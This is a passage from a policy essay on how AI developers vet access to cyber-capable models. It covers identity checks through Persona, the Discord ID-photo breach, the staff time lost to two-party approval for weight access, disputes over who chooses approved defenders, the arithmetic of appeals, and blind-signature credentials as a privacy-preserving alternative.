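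A developer could learn how its own check performs by recording rejections for each country and document type, and by asking volunteers to report their skin tone. It should also offer an alternative, such as a video call with trained staff, to people the software repeatedly rejects. Checking documents against official records, such as a driving licence database, would help where the issuer allows it.

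### Stored identity documents

Identity checks create a collection of documents that thieves may want to steal. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that someone had broken into 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer service. Discord estimated in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder might have seen the government ID photographs of about 70,000 users. SecurityWeek reported in *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* that the hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs. That would be at least 28 per affected user, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

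5CA had the photographs because it used them to review appeals of decisions about people's ages. AI developers face the same difficulty, because the records they need to handle appeals and catch people who buy accounts also give thieves more to steal.

Persona, rather than Anthropic, collects and stores the images. Anthropic views them through Persona's system when it needs to, such as to decide an appeal. Persona may use the data to provide verification and improve its fraud prevention, but Anthropic doesn't use it to train its models. Anthropic limits how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page doesn't list the limits.

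A breach at Persona would be more serious because two AI companies use it. An intruder who reached both companies' records could learn who has approved access to offensive AI tools, and therefore whose login is worth stealing. Fortune (2026) reported in February that people had found front-end files from Persona's software online. These files are the code a website sends to visitors' browsers, so finding them is much less serious than finding ID photographs.

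Press reaction to Claude's identity checks in April 2026 was wary. Help Net Security wrote in *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* that the checks might prove unpopular and could undermine the company's reputation for privacy. It also pointed out that Discord had delayed a wider rollout of face scans and ID checks after users objected. One outlet's prediction is weak evidence of how many Claude users minded. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing the share of people who leave when asked to verify their identity.

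### What staff lose

When Anthropic proposed two-party control in 2023, it wrote that security "can sometimes interfere with productivity", but that creative methods could limit the effect. It didn't describe the methods or measure the effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its new code review rules had not significantly slowed engineering, but it gave no figures, and the statement didn't cover requests for access to model weights.

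The time people lose to access requests depends mostly on how often they need access. Suppose an engineer waits 15 minutes for an answer and loses another 15 minutes returning to the task. The 600 requests a year in the earlier example would take 40 engineers 300 hours, or seven and a half hours each. If all 40 needed access every working day, they would make 9,200 requests a year and lose 4,600 hours, or 115 hours each. That is about half an hour a day, enough for people to start looking for ways round the rule. These figures exclude the approvers' time.

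Average approval times can hide the longest delays. An engineer in London who needs the weights at nine in the morning may have to wait because the approvers in San Francisco are asleep. The developer can put approvers in each time zone or let people request access the day before. Either is better than using emergency access for a routine scheduling problem.

Two-party authorization accounts for a small part of a developer's security staffing. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, within the 5–10% anticipated in its standard. Staff counts don't include lost work, such as experiments that researchers never run because getting access seems too much trouble.

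A developer could measure the delay approvals cause by introducing them to its teams in random order and comparing how long similar tasks take with and without them. The developer's overall output would be a poor measure, because AI writes a growing share of the code, which could hide a slowdown.

### Who chooses the defenders

Security firms compete partly on their tools, so a developer that decides who gets the best models affects which firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had recently extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. A firm with a good product but no contacts at Anthropic would have been at a disadvantage. Developers benefit commercially from selective access because they can sell a dangerous ability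 at lower risk.

At a June panel covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast argued that private companies shouldn't settle these questions alone. He wanted a public, transparent process like the one the industry developed in the 1990s for disclosing software flaws, and warned that without one, developers might leave out organizations that critical infrastructure depends on. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology policy think tank, estimated that China was only three to six months behind the United States. If he is right, a defender who waits six months for access may get the model no earlier than its attackers get something similar.

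Developers reply that vetting widens access. OpenAI's Sasha Baker told CNN in April that the company should not be among "the sole determinants of who gets access" (Gold 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). She wanted to reach defenders beyond the Fortune 50, and OpenAI was opening its program to vetted federal, state and local agencies. OpenAI uses what it calls objective criteria, including identity checks, to reach legitimate users of all sizes, and in April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its plans also covered hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Anthropic says it aims to get these abilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can".

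The two sides are partly comparing vetting with different alternatives. Published tiers clearly widen access compared with a model that refuses everyone's security requests. Anthropic's record supports this. In April it offered Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, and since October an independent researcher with a paid plan has been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models. The tiers narrow access compared with a model open to everyone, and critics are concerned about who decides which users qualify.

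Published criteria only partly address that concern, because Anthropic can refuse an applicant who meets them and OpenAI doesn't explain its refusals. Letting government decide would raise other problems, as the secret selection of customers in June did. An independent body could apply the criteria instead, much as CREST accredits testing firms. Developers could still refuse a firm, but they would have to state a reason that the body could review.

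Access is also of little use to an organization without the staff to act on the results. Garg pointed out that using a frontier model to find vulnerabilities means running it, confirming what it finds, ranking the problems and patching them at scale. A rural telephone company may be unable to do any of this. It would probably gain more from hiring a vetted security firm than from having its own approved account, so small organizations also benefit when such firms are approved quickly.

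### What appeals would cost

If all 3,087 people refused in the opening example appealed, and reviewers reinstated 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, the number of honest people still refused would fall from 2,997 to about 599, or about seven for each malicious applicant still refused. At half an hour per appeal, the reviews would take about 1,540 hours, less than one person's working year.

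The reviewers would also let in nine malicious applicants, one for every 266 honest people reinstated, raising the number of attackers with access from ten to 19. By the earlier illustration, appeals are worthwhile if the harm an attacker does is 10 times what an honest user gains, but not if it is 1,000 times. For exploit writing, they would be worthwhile only if reviewers reinstated fewer than about 2.7% of malicious applicants. A developer could therefore allow appeals on the existing evidence for defensive access, but require new, independently checkable evidence for offensive tools.

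### Proving a fact without showing an ID

A developer often needs to know one fact about a customer, such as that a trusted body has certified them as a penetration tester. Cryptography lets the customer prove this without revealing their name. One method is the blind signature, which David Chaum described in the early 1980s.

1. The tester picks a random serial number, 5, and a secret number, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the certifying body.
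2. The body checks her identity and certificates. It signs by raising the 7 she sent to the power of its secret number, which leaves 28, and returns the result.
3. She divides 28 by her secret number, 2, to get 14. This is the body's signature on her serial number, though the body has seen neither 5 nor 14.
4. She gives the developer 5 and 14. The developer cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, the serial number. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, only the certifying body could have produced a signature that passes this test.

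The developer learns that the certifying body certified someone, but the body can't tell which account that person opened. If the body signs only one serial number per person, the developer can ban a misused account and that person can't open another. The developer and its supplier would hold no ID photographs that could be stolen, although the certifying body would still have to protect its own records.

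An anonymous credential wouldn't prove what the tester intends, and she could sell it unless it were tied to something she would be reluctant to hand over. It would also remove the deterrent of giving a real name. That loss seems acceptable for defensive work but much less so for offensive tools, where a developer needs to know whom to call when an attack begins. Some related schemes let a designated party reveal the name behind a credential, and a program could require two separate organizations to agree before anyone did so.

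Anthropic currently refuses digital IDs, although some mobile driving licences can confirm a single fact, such as the holder's age, without revealing other details. A camera can't easily distinguish a real digital licence from a picture of one, which may explain the refusal. A cryptographic check wouldn't need a camera, so Anthropic could start by accepting these licences where it only needs to confirm that a user is an adult.
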